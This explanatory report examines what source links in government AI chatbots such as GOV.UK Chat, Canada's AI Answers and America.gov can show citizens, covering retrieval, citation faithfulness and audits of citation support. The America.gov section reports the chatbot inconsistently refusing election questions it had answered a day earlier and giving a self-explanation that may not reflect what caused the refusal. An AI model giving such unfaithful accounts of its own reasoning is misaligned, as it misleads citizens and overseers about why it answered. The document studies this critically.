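# Source links and explanations in government AI chatbots: what they can truthfully tell a citizen

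## How a government chatbot produces an answer and its links

A government chatbot answers citizens' questions about taxes, benefits, visas and other public business in ordinary sentences, using pages the government has already published. Several governments now run or test one that writes its answers with generative AI. Britain added GOV.UK Chat to its official app in 2026. Canada has been testing a service called AI Answers since the summer of 2025. The United States launched America.gov in September 2026, and it draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). Singapore was testing its own chatbot in August 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026).

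Government chatbots in Britain and Canada show one or more links to official pages under the answer. Each link is a citation, which ties the answer, or one sentence of it, to a source page. People may take the link to mean that the system found the page, that the page supports the answer, that the system used the page to produce the answer, or that they can safely act on the answer. Which of these four claims a link can support depends first on how the link got there.

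GOV.UK Chat is a useful example because its makers have published a fair amount about how it works. The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), builds the chatbot and runs GOV.UK, the British government's website. The chatbot answers from government guidance, which explains the rules in plain language, rather than from the law itself.

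### From prototype to app

GDS built the first prototype in July 2023. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five phases of testing, the first three inside government, where colleagues tried hard to make the system misbehave. Two public pilots followed. In the first, on the web, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. In the second, inside the app, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports these figures and a latest accuracy score of 90%. During this work, GDS replaced the OpenAI model described in its *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024) with Anthropic's Claude.

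GDS opened the chatbot to users of the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it more than 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that month, as Trendall reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). Users must opt in to the chatbot.

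The chatbot is taking longer to reach the GOV.UK website. In *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), GDS announced that it meant to make the chatbot widely available across GOV.UK, and in March 2026 it expected to start testing ways of doing so later that year. In May 2026 it said only that it planned to explore the web "in the future". *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) still describes an experimental tool in the app.

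Much of what follows comes from *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that DSIT published in October 2025 for the second pilot. Some of it is out of date. DSIT then limited access to 2,000 people for four weeks and planned to withdraw it afterwards, but any user of the app can now opt in. The record lists the model as Claude Sonnet 4. GDS's 2026 posts mention Claude models without giving a version, and GDS built the system so that it can swap in newer ones. The record also puts the searchable collection at about 100,000 pages, while the launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), gives a figure of 80,000 pages of guidance. The difference may only reflect how the pages were counted. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a later GDS engineering post, explains many of the steps in more detail, but it also describes the version that GDS tested in 2025.

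### Trained-in knowledge and retrieved pages

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of writing to produce text piece by piece, each time predicting what comes next. Training leaves many facts and phrasings in the model, which it can then state without consulting a page. Research papers call this trained-in knowledge parametric memory. It has two drawbacks for a government. It ends at the date the training text ended, and it has no reliable record of which page a fact came from.

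GDS's remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first finds passages relevant to the question and a language model then writes an answer with those passages in view. The alternative was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on GOV.UK's own text. GDS concluded in its archived project summary, *GOV.UK Chat*, that RAG gives more accurate and relevant answers because the content changes so often. A fine-tuned model would need new training to take in a change, whereas RAG only needs an update to the collection that the system searches. GOV.UK's publishing software sends that collection a fresh copy of a page each time someone publishes or edits it.

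The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. Suppose a grant page on GOV.UK carries the line "Apply within 60 days; carers have 90 days." Until April, the same page gave everyone 30 days. A citizen asks the chatbot how long they have to apply. The right answer is 60 days, or 90 if the citizen is a carer. A model trained on the old page may well have learned "30 days". If its training ended before April, it can get the new limits only from a passage that the search supplies.

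RAG does not remove what the model learned in training. The model needs that knowledge to write, since it includes the meaning of "carer" and the ability to form a sentence. According to DSIT, GDS instructs the model to "ignore any of its previous training data". An instruction is more text in the model's input. It changes which outputs are likely, often very effectively, but it does not switch off a part of the model, and nobody can conclude from the instruction alone that training had no influence on a given answer. GDS publishes the chatbot's program logic but keeps the prompts, including the full wording of this instruction, private. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that this is partly because GDS's own tests showed that the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage.

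The help page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), gives users a simpler account: "It only uses GOV.UK guidance to answer questions." This is right about which pages the system can search, but as a description of everything that shapes the answer, it states what GDS intends.

### One question, step by step

The system first runs simple software checks on the citizen's question. If it contains what looks like a phone number, email address or bank card number, the system rejects the question and tells the user why. A guardrail, a filter for unwanted content, also blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything.

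The system then routes the message. A language model classifies it, for instance as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK content can answer, and the type determines the next step. After the web pilot, GDS added the option of responding to an ambiguous question with a clarifying question. This should help a citizen who asks "how long do I have?" without naming the grant. It is less likely to help the carer, because the system has not yet fetched the page that shows that being a carer matters.

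The search runs over an index that GDS prepares in advance. GOV.UK holds more than 700,000 pages. GDS filters out types of document that are likely to contain personal data or that don't suit a chatbot, leaving the 100,000 or so pages in the record. It then splits those pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 sections, called chunks. An embedding model, Amazon's Titan, turns each section into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The model does the same to the question, and the search returns the sections whose numbers are closest to the question's. The search can therefore match "How long have I got?" with "Apply within 60 days", although the two share no words. The deadline for a different grant would also be a close match, because the search measures only similarity in meaning.

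The chatbot therefore sorts the results a second time, a step called re-ranking. GDS reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and gave the types different weights, so that more current and relevant material ranks higher. If an old announcement still carried the 30-day limit, re-ranking should push it below the grant page.

The system then sends Claude the question and the best sections, each with a description of its page and the headings above it. Claude writes an answer under instructions to rely only on GOV.UK guidance, and gives a partial answer when the guidance covers only part of the question. The system also sends the user's earlier messages as context, and DSIT mentions "previous question and answer examples" as another input. The links under the answer don't point to the earlier messages or the examples.

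Before the citizen sees the draft, the system runs it through a language model once more to filter for advice (which the chatbot is not meant to give), language, tone and quality. DSIT's list of these checks does not include comparing the answer with its links. GDS scores how strictly answers follow the retrieved text, but as part of its evaluations. After these checks, the answer appears with its links and a reminder to check it, on average 10.7 seconds after the question.

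### Where the list of links comes from

The software can link to every page that the search retrieved, or it can prompt the model to list which of the retrieved sections it used and link only to those.

Two bug reports from outside government show how the first method can produce unrelated links. In GitLab's *Duo Chat adds unrelated sources to its answers*, a user reports that the software company's assistant apparently searched the documentation, found nothing helpful, answered from its training data and then linked every snippet it had considered. A report on the wiki software XWiki describes a correct answer that came from one page but appeared with eight sources, seven of them unrelated. That report suggests the second method as a fix. Because the prompt already numbers the sections, the software can ask the model which ones it relied on and link only those.

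GOV.UK Chat seems to have moved from the first method to the second. According to GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the source list began as an aid for developers, who wanted to see which pages the system "had deemed relevant". Testers valued the list, and GDS kept it. In the 2025 version, the model writes the list itself. DSIT describes the model's output as an answer plus "a list of GOV.UK sources used to generate the answer". The engineering post describes a fixed output format and credits GDS's work on the prompt with ensuring that the model cites the content it uses and does not make up web addresses. The published notes to the code, *govuk-chat*, define a source as a section "used as the supporting content" for an answer. None of these documents describes how software turns the model's list into links on a screen, so the software may add or drop some. Most likely, the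 citizen sees the pages whose sections the model listed.

GDS has described the links as leading to the pages the chatbot "has used to create the answer". The system can log that the search retrieved a section of a page and that the model put that section on its list, but "used" also implies that the section affected the answer. The model generates the list as it generates the answer, by predicting text, and nothing in the published design separately measures what the answer depended on. The list could look the same whether the model wrote "60 days" because the search had supplied the grant page or because a more recent round of training had included the new page.

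The page a citizen opens can also differ from what the model received in two ways. First, the model receives sections, while the link leads to a whole page, which may have other sections that the search did not pick out. This usually helps the citizen, since a carer who follows the link might find a rule that the answer left out. Second, the page may have changed since the model answered. The app keeps a conversation history, according to GDS's privacy notice for GOV.UK Chat (2025), so a citizen who asked about the invented grant in March and got the answer "30 days" could reopen the conversation in May, follow the link and find 60. The answer would then look like a mistake, even though it matched the page in March.

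Canada made different choices for AI Answers. When a question comes in, the system searches for and downloads particular government pages instead of using a prepared index of page text (Canada.ca Experience Office, 2025). The trials ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A single link appears below the answer, under the heading "Check your answer and take the next step". Gil Côté, the product manager, argues that a list of links leaves people wondering which page is right and which to trust. He makes this case in *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), a talk which the Canada School of Public Service published. The government expects to launch the service in the financial year 2026–27, according to its *Guidance for the design of AI help applications on Canada.ca*.

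The Canadian heading presents one link as both confirmation of the answer and the next step, but these may be different pages. For example, a page of rules may best confirm a deadline, while the next step is a form. When officials from four partner departments reviewed answers in the third trial, their most common criticism was that the link led to a general topic page instead of the specific page the user needed.

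## Whether citing sources counts as explaining an answer

Canada's link appears under the heading "Check your answer and take the next step", which invites the citizen to look something up. GDS says the chatbot "has used" the linked pages, which is a claim about what caused the answer. In everyday speech, people might call either kind of link an explanation, but whether it is one depends on what the citizen wanted to know.

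Suppose the chatbot tells a citizen that they have 60 days to apply for the invented grant and links to the grant page, and the citizen asks "Why?" They may want to know why they should believe that the limit is 60 days. A reply to that is a justification, an account of why an answer is correct. Here it would quote the line "Apply within 60 days; carers have 90 days" and point out that the citizen is not a carer. Or they may want to know why the chatbot came out with "60 days". A reply to that is a causal explanation, an account of what made the system give this answer. It might mention the section that the search retrieved, GDS's instructions, or something the model learned in training. (The citizen could also be asking why the government chose 60 days, but that is a question about policy, and the grant page doesn't answer it.)

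A link on its own only gives the citizen a place to look. They have to open the page, find the relevant line and check that it covers their case. If it does, they have a justification for the chatbot's answer. But they can't learn from the page why the chatbot wrote "60 days", because the page has no record of how the answer was produced.

When dealing with each other, people easily distinguish the evidence for an answer from what produced it. A benefits officer may know the limit by heart and look up the page only to show it to you. The page gives you good reason to believe the answer, even though it came from the officer's memory. The philosopher Carl Hempel made much the same distinction in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), between why-questions that ask for reasons to believe a claim and those that ask for an explanation of a fact.

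### Why this rather than that

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, reviewed research from philosophy and psychology in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and concluded that why-questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. A good answer identifies what made the difference between the two.

What the grant page can explain depends on which alternative the citizen has in mind. Someone who remembers the old limit is asking, "Why 60 rather than 30?" The page is sufficient reason to believe the answer, because it now gives the limit as 60. It may also have caused the answer, if the model had learned the old limit in training and the retrieved section changed its answer to 60.

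A carer who gets the same answer might ask why the chatbot said 60 days rather than 90. The linked page contains both numbers, so it usefully shows the carer that "60 days" is wrong for them. But it can't explain why the chatbot gave 60, because the model would have had the same page either way. Perhaps the carer never mentioned caring for anyone, or the model left out the second half of the line, but a link wouldn't show either of these causes.

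In *The Structure and Function of Explanations* (2006), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo argues that explanations fit new information into what a person already believes, in a way that helps the person generalise. "You have 60 days because you aren't a carer; carers have 90" does this. Someone who expects to start caring for a parent next month can use it to work out what would change. A link alone doesn't help in this way until the citizen has read the page and worked out how it fits with what they already believe.

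### The argument, premise by premise

The case for calling a citation an explanation runs like this:

1. An explanation is an answer to a why-question.
2. "Because this page says so" answers a why-question.
3. A citation tells the reader "because this page says so".
4. Therefore a citation is an explanation.

The opening definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question has good support. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which Lombrozo co-authored, adopts it from earlier research. But the definition is broad enough to include "Because I said so" and answers that are false. This fits ordinary usage, since people do talk about bad explanations. It also means the argument can show only that a citation is an explanation of some sort, possibly a poor one, and not which why-question the citation answers.

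"Because this page says so" is a reasonable answer to "Why should I believe this?" if the page contains the claim and its publisher is in a good position to know, as a government is about its own grant. As an answer to "Why did the chatbot give this answer?", it is a claim about what happened inside a computer system, and it can be false even when the page is accurate, current and relevant.

The premise about what a citation tells the reader is weaker than it looks, because a link alone doesn't show that the chatbot based its answer on the linked page. Readers infer that connection themselves or get it from the heading above the links. "Used to create this answer" makes the connection explicit, "Sources" suggests it, and "More on this topic" barely hints at it.

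So the conclusion holds for one sense of "why". When the cited page supports the answer, the citation gives the citizen at least the main part of the explanation of why the answer is correct. It does not follow that the citation explains why the system gave that answer, which is a different question.

Researchers use "explanation" in both senses. Kim and colleagues use it for the supporting details a language model gives with its answer. One of their questions was whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. A model might answer yes and add that Paris hosted in 1900, 1924 and 2024, and Tokyo in 1964 and 2021. The dates show why "yes" is correct, but Kim and colleagues say they assume nothing about whether such details describe how the model reached its answer. Their experiment on reliance treats clickable sources as a separate feature, though a footnote grants that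 sources could count as part of an explanation.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the causal sense of explanation. They cite a dictionary definition of "attribute" as explaining something by indicating a cause, and they require the cited document to have had a causal effect on the statement. They class citations that a model writes along with its answer as self-explanations, meaning the model's own explanations of that answer. GOV.UK Chat's source list appears to be a self-explanation, since the model writes it. But a self-explanation can be false, and Wallat and colleagues warn that citations of this kind come with no guarantee. The same link can therefore be a good part of an explanation in Kim and colleagues' sense and a false explanation in Wallat and colleagues' sense.

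### Backing an answer and causing it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) names and formally defines these two relations. Corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports the output, while contributive attribution identifies one that helped cause it.

Write *z* for a statement in the answer, such as "the limit is 60 days", and *s* for a source. The corroborative score is:

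*v*(*z*, *s*) = 1 if *s* corroborates *z*, and 0 otherwise.

Depending on how strictly it is defined, "corroborates" may require the source to contain the same words as the statement, to contain a fair paraphrase, or only to logically imply it. The formula does not include the model, so the same sources would back the same sentence if a different model had written it.

Contributive attribution has to bring the model in. Worledge and colleagues imagine a second version of the model, trained on everything except *s*, which receives the same question. Call its answer *y*′. One version of the contributive score is:

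*v*(*z*, *s*) = 1 if *y*′ fails to corroborate *z*, and 0 if it still does.

Worledge and colleagues use the diameter of the moon as their running example, which the original model gives as 3,475 kilometres. If the model trained without a source *s* would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", the exact figure no longer follows from the answer, so *s* counts as contributive. If it would answer "3,475,000 meters", the meaning is the same and *s* does not count. Earlier research mostly measured the change in the model's loss, which is roughly how much more or less likely the original wording becomes without the source. Worledge and colleagues object that this measure does not reflect meaning.

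Their contributive definition covers only sources in the training data. A page that the search supplies with the question is part of the model's input instead, and they leave most of the complications of that case to future work. The underlying idea is easy to apply here too. One can remove the retrieved section from the input, ask again, and see whether the answer changes.

Whether a source corroborates an answer is separate from whether it caused the answer. If the model learned the new limit in a recent round of training, the grant page corroborates "60 days" even though removing the page from the input might not change the answer. Conversely, Worledge and colleagues note that methods for tracing outputs to training data sometimes flag sources whose content is unrelated to the output, and a list of those would be little use to a citizen. Someone who asks about a deadline mostly needs corroboration.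 The cause matters more to whoever has to fix a wrong answer. A page that contradicts "30 days" shows that the answer is wrong, but not whether the fault lies in the training, the search or the ranking.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out a related distinction between plausible and faithful explanations of an AI model's output. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper gives the example of a separate component that learns from explanations written by people and then produces text about a model's decision. Its text will tend to be convincing, but nothing ties it to how the model decided.

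They conclude that researchers should not measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation looks, because those people cannot see how the model worked. The same applies to links. GDS's testers valued the source list, which is evidence that the list is useful or reassuring but doesn't show what produced the answers.

A citation can be plausible without supporting the answer. A link to an official page with a promising title may convince someone who never opens it, even if the page gives a different limit from the one in the answer. Support can be checked by comparing the answer with the page, but judging plausibility requires studying readers, and judging faithfulness requires investigating the system.

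There is some reason to expect language models' explanations to be more plausible than faithful. Kim and colleagues observe that the models give supporting details by default, which they attribute to training on human ratings, since people tend to prefer longer responses. They also cite psychological research in which people favoured longer and more detailed explanations. Training on such ratings rewards explanations that people like, but does not directly reward those that accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

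"Faithfulness" can mean that the chatbot actually used the cited document to produce its answer, but some papers, as Wallat and colleagues point out, use the word for how well the document supports the answer. An official who reads that a chatbot has a high faithfulness score should find out which of the two the score measures, because a chatbot could score perfectly on support even if it had used none of the documents it cited.

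### Late links, long documents and conflicting pages

Some systems write the answer first and then run a separate search for pages to cite. Wallat and colleagues describe two such designs: in one, the model answers without any retrieved pages, and in the other, it has retrieved pages in view as it writes, but the citations come from a new search afterwards. They call the links in both designs unfaithful "by design", because the choice of link does not reflect how the answer was produced. A link added afterwards may still be an excellent justification. A page that gives the 60-day limit is an equally good reason to believe the answer whether or not the model read it. The new search might even find a page that did shape the answer, but only by chance.

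Suppose an answer links to a 40-page document, and the 60-day rule is on page 31. By Worledge and colleagues' formula, the document corroborates the answer. But a citizen would have to read through a long document to find the rule, so in practice the link is a poor pointer. Quoting the sentence from page 31 beside the link would turn it into a justification. The link is also much too broad as a causal account, since a system like GOV.UK Chat would probably have sent the model only a few sections of the document.

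Long documents are also more likely to contradict themselves, for instance when an annex still gives last year's limit. Worledge and colleagues assume that no source contradicts itself. In strict logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a self-contradictory document would count as support for every possible answer.

The contradiction may instead be between two pages. For example, the grant page might give 60 days while an old announcement still gives 30. A link to the announcement would then be a valid corroborative attribution for "30 days", which is wrong. To justify 60 rather than 30, the citizen needs a reason to prefer the grant page, such as its date or status. Worledge and colleagues' framework can rank the sources that support a statement by trustworthiness, but that doesn't settle which of two conflicting statements to believe.

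The citizen may also be unable to see the cause. If re-ranking had placed the announcement too low for the model to receive it, the citizen would see a link to the grant page but no sign that the system had also retrieved the announcement.

### Refusals and the case of America.gov

When a chatbot refuses to answer a question, it makes no claim about the subject that a linked page could support. The citizen can still ask why it refused, and people had reason to ask this about America.gov within hours of its launch on 29 September 2026.

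The General Services Administration, which provides shared services to the rest of the US government, runs America.gov, and the White House's National Design Studio built it. Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, reports that the site's chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok and links to the official pages "behind each answer".

On launch day, Associated Press reporters asked the chatbot about the 2020 presidential election. It replied that official federal sources do not show that widespread fraud changed the outcome, which contradicts a claim President Trump has made for years. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the replies began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. When reporters asked about the election again, the chatbot said it couldn't answer "political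 questions". It gave the same response when they asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

The news agency AFP found a similar change overnight. The chatbot answered a question about voter fraud on 29 September, but when asked the same question the next day, it replied, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections" (*US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, AFP report in The Straits Times, 2026).

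*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot was inconsistent in refusing the question when several journalists at the news site Axios tested it on 30 September. Lotz asked at around 9:15 a.m. and got a refusal, as did an editor in New Jersey, but a colleague in Arkansas was told that Biden had won. Rewording the question sometimes changed the response. By the time the article came out that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers again.

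Reports also differ on inflation. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) says CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale found that the chatbot had stopped answering a question about whether Trump inherited the worst inflation in history. On the same day, AFP asked whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever, and the chatbot answered that official data did not support this. Both reports may be right, since the questions were worded differently and the chatbot's answers were inconsistent that day.

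None of this coverage established the cause. Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot, and Fortune blamed the White House outright in a headline, but AFP called it unclear whether the administration had adjusted the settings. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A question might be borderline for what the model treats as too political, so the response varies by chance. Gemini and Grok might handle it differently. Some users might have received stored answers, which the site may keep for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, also thought chance could be responsible, but added that guardrails might be shaping the output to suit the president or his party. The White House said only that the site would "continue to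 be updated". The General Services Administration did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about the guardrails, and the chatbot replied that it could not share its internal instructions.

A missing source probably doesn't explain the refusals. Dale noted that the earlier answers relied on official federal information, and on 30 September some users were still getting the election result while others got refusals. If the same pages were available to both groups, the pages can't explain the difference. The chatbot's self-explanation, that it doesn't provide political commentary, is plausible but may not be faithful, because the same chatbot had answered the same question a day earlier. If the government had published a rule that put election results outside the service's scope, a link to that rule could have justified the refusal, but it would not have proved that the rule caused it.

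The influences that might explain a refusal also affect ordinary answers. Lotz argues that on America.gov, models, instructions and guardrails that the public can't see shape statements that carry the government's authority. The same applies to GOV.UK Chat, which the Government Digital Service judges on more than whether its responses agree with retrieved pages. The criteria include correct handling of out-of-scope questions and "reputational safety", which covers the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content. A team may have good reasons for every change it makes to meet such criteria, but a list of sources doesn't show those changes. For example, if an instruction to keep answers short led the model to leave out the 90 days for carers, the link under the answer would still lead to the grant page.

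## Whether the cited page supports the answer

A page supports an answer if it says what the answer says. A citizen or a journalist can check this by reading both, without access to the system.

### The "according to" test

A chatbot's answer rarely uses the same words as the page it cites, so researchers need a rule for deciding whether the page supports the answer. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A sentence meets it if an ordinary reader would still agree with the sentence after "According to this page" is added to the front. For example, if a grant page gives applicants 60 days, "According to the grant page, you have 30 days to apply" fails the test.

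The reader has to work out what the sentence means in its conversation. In the paper's running example, someone asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "25 years old". The reply can only be understood as a claim when it is read with the question. A source that dates Harrison's birth to February 1943 and the album to November 1968 supports that claim, although the reader has to subtract. People can disagree about how much a reader may add. For example, a source showing that three films run for a total of 558 minutes supports a claim about the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy.

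When Rashkin and colleagues gave the test to annotators, they first hid the source and asked only whether the answer was understandable, because readers who can see the source may use it to fill in whatever the answer left unclear. Then they showed the source and asked whether it supported all the information in the answer. They instructed annotators not to rate an answer as fully attributable if it used misleading wording, slightly altered a detail or left out important context.

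An outdated page can fully support an outdated answer, because the test does not measure whether the source is right. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures. For a government chatbot, someone has to separately make sure the page is current and its guidance matches the law.

### Counting sentences and citations

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two scores for how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. An evaluator needs both, because a system that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision.

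Suppose a chatbot gives a four-sentence answer about the invented grant and cites pages after the first three sentences but not the last.

| Sentence | Pages cited | Full support? | Apt citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have 60 days to apply. | Grant page; old announcement giving 30 days | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| You can apply online or by post. | Application page | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| You need proof of address and proof of income. | Page on proof of address; page on proof of income | Yes, from both together | 2 of 2 |
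| Most people hear back within two weeks. | None | No | None given |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 75%. Four of the five citations are appropriate, so citation precision is 80%. Each page cited for the third sentence covers only half of it, but Liu and colleagues count both citations as appropriate because the sentence needs both pages for full support. The last sentence may well be true, but it lowers recall because Liu and colleagues want a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", since what seems obvious to one reader may be new to another.

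GOV.UK Chat puts its links under the whole answer, so an evaluator would have to use looser definitions of recall and precision. Recall would be the share of sentences that at least one linked page supports, and precision would be the share of links that support at least one sentence. An answer could score well on both even if the citizen still had to work out which page to open for which claim.

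### The 2023 audit of search engines

Liu and colleagues had 34 annotators score cited answers from four search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Each engine received 1,450 queries, which ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. YouChat lowered the first average, with 11.1% of its sentences fully supported, compared with 58.7% to 68.7% for the other three. The share of citations that supported their sentence ranged from 63.6% for YouChat to 89.5% for Bing Chat.

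The companies' systems have changed so much since early 2023 that these numbers are out of date. But the audit also found that a well-cited answer can still be a poor one, and this still applies. Bing Chat often copied or closely paraphrased its sources. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so the citations supported the answer but the answer didn't address the question. Bing Chat had the highest citation precision of the four systems and the lowest ratings for helpfulness. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between the two measures, although four systems provide only weak evidence of a general rule.

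### Letting a model do the checking

The annotators took about four minutes per answer, which is too slow for a service that handles thousands of questions. Many evaluators therefore use an entailment check. A program prompts a language model to determine whether a passage entails a sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the passage is. The passage "Apply within 60 days; carers have 90 days" entails "Carers get longer than other people", contradicts "Everyone has 30 days", and leaves open whether you can apply by post.

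In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested how well models notice when a citation doesn't support its claim. Verma took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them. The easy version replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document. The medium version, possible only for court opinions, used another case cited nearby in the same opinion. The hard version kept the right case but changed the page number. The model then received the paragraph and the text at the new citation, and had to decide whether the text supported the paragraph.

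Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the easy swaps and 74% to 93% of the medium ones. When the swap led to the wrong page of the right case, they caught only 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. In one example, the opinion quoted a line about judging statements in context, but the substituted page described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed a sentence to the page that the page doesn't contain. In about two-thirds of GPT-5's misses, its explanation used "expressly states" or "explicitly says" about something that isn't on the page. Verma concludes that the models were accepting a shared topic as support.

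The models that caught more errors often rejected more good citations. In court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the citations to the wrong page, the most of any model, but also rejected 34.9% of the good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong ones and rejected only 4.1% of the good ones. If 100 in every 1,000 citations pointed to the wrong page, GPT-4o would catch about 61 of them and wrongly reject 314 good ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about 37 and wrongly reject another 37. Telling the models to check the specific page raised detection in court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but every model then rejected more good citations.

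The true detection rates may be somewhat higher, because a few of the altered citations may still have supported their claims by chance. Companies have also released newer models since then, and government guidance is plainer than case law, which should make checking easier. Still, a search by meaning can return the deadline for a different grant, and a checker that accepts a shared topic as support could miss the error.

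### Audits from 2025 and 2026

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is an audit by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC. Professional journalists rated more than 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave about the news. They found serious sourcing problems in a third of the answers and major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information, in a fifth. Serious sourcing problems are a broader category than lack of support because they can also include missing sources.

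Much of the 2026 research concerns deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) surveys earlier results. In one benchmark, the share of citations whose page supported the claim ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another, which used 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks used different tasks and scoring, so the gap between 94% and 65% is weak evidence of which systems are better. The paper's own study tests whether cited web addresses exist, which is easier to check. A system that can link only to pages in its own index should rarely cite an address that doesn't exist.

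*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) measured both of Liu and colleagues' scores automatically on a deep research system called AI-Q. Citation precision was 87.6%, but recall was 64.5%. Most citations supported their statements, but about a third of the statements that needed support didn't fully have it, so a reader who checked only the links would have overestimated how well the system's statements were supported. Two simple fixes, one of which added guidance on citing to the prompt, each raised recall by 5%.

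A chatbot's links can also work and lead to relevant pages that don't support its answers. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) scored deep research agents separately on whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it backed the claim. As the agents searched more, the third score, factual accuracy, fell consistently, while the first two stayed stable. GOV.UK Chat may avoid much of this problem because it works from a few sections of one website, but its links would still work and look relevant whether or not they supported the answer.

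A good source may not support the answer that cites it. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, rated 1,517 references that nine chatbots gave in July 2025 for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. The chatbots' average scores ran from 11.65 to 15.48 out of 20. These scores describe the source, not whether it supports a particular sentence. Almost any GOV.UK page would score well on authority, even one that contradicts the chatbot's answer.

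### What the answer leaves out

Suppose a carer asks about the invented grant and the chatbot replies, "You have 60 days to apply," with a link to the grant page, which gives carers 90 days. An entailment check would most likely pass the sentence, and citation recall and precision would then both be one out of one. But the answer is wrong for a carer, and one who reads it on day 70 may give up on the grant with 20 days left to apply.

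The check misses the error because it only tests whether each sentence in the answer is supported. The chatbot left out the extra 30 days for carers, so there is no sentence about them to test. Adding more citations to the same page or using a better entailment model wouldn't change that.

Rashkin and colleagues' full standard works better if the carer has mentioned caring for someone. Then "you have 60 days" means "you, a carer, have 60 days", and the page contradicts it. But an automated check that receives only the sentence and the page has no information about who "you" refers to. If the carer never mentioned it, a human annotator has the harder task of deciding whether the rule for carers is important context that the answer should have included. A strict annotator would probably say yes, since nothing in the conversation rules out that the person is a carer.

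The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) reports that where the rules differ between the UK's four nations, several models presented one nation's rules as if they applied across the UK. Such an answer can mislead a reader in Scotland even if it matches an official page word for word.

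To catch an omission, an evaluator needs a list of the facts that a good answer would contain. Factual recall, which is different from citation recall, is the share of those facts that the answer includes. For the grant, the list might contain the general limit and the limit for carers, so "You have 60 days" would score 50%. The evaluator would catch this omission only if the person who wrote the list had thought to include carers.

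### How GDS grades GOV.UK Chat

GDS uses six criteria that separate these problems. Groundedness means the answer strictly follows the retrieved content. Factual accuracy means every fact matches GOV.UK, and factual completeness means the answer includes all the necessary details. The other three are reliability, reputational safety, and relevance and answer rate. The answer "You have 60 days" would pass on groundedness and probably on accuracy, but should fail on completeness.

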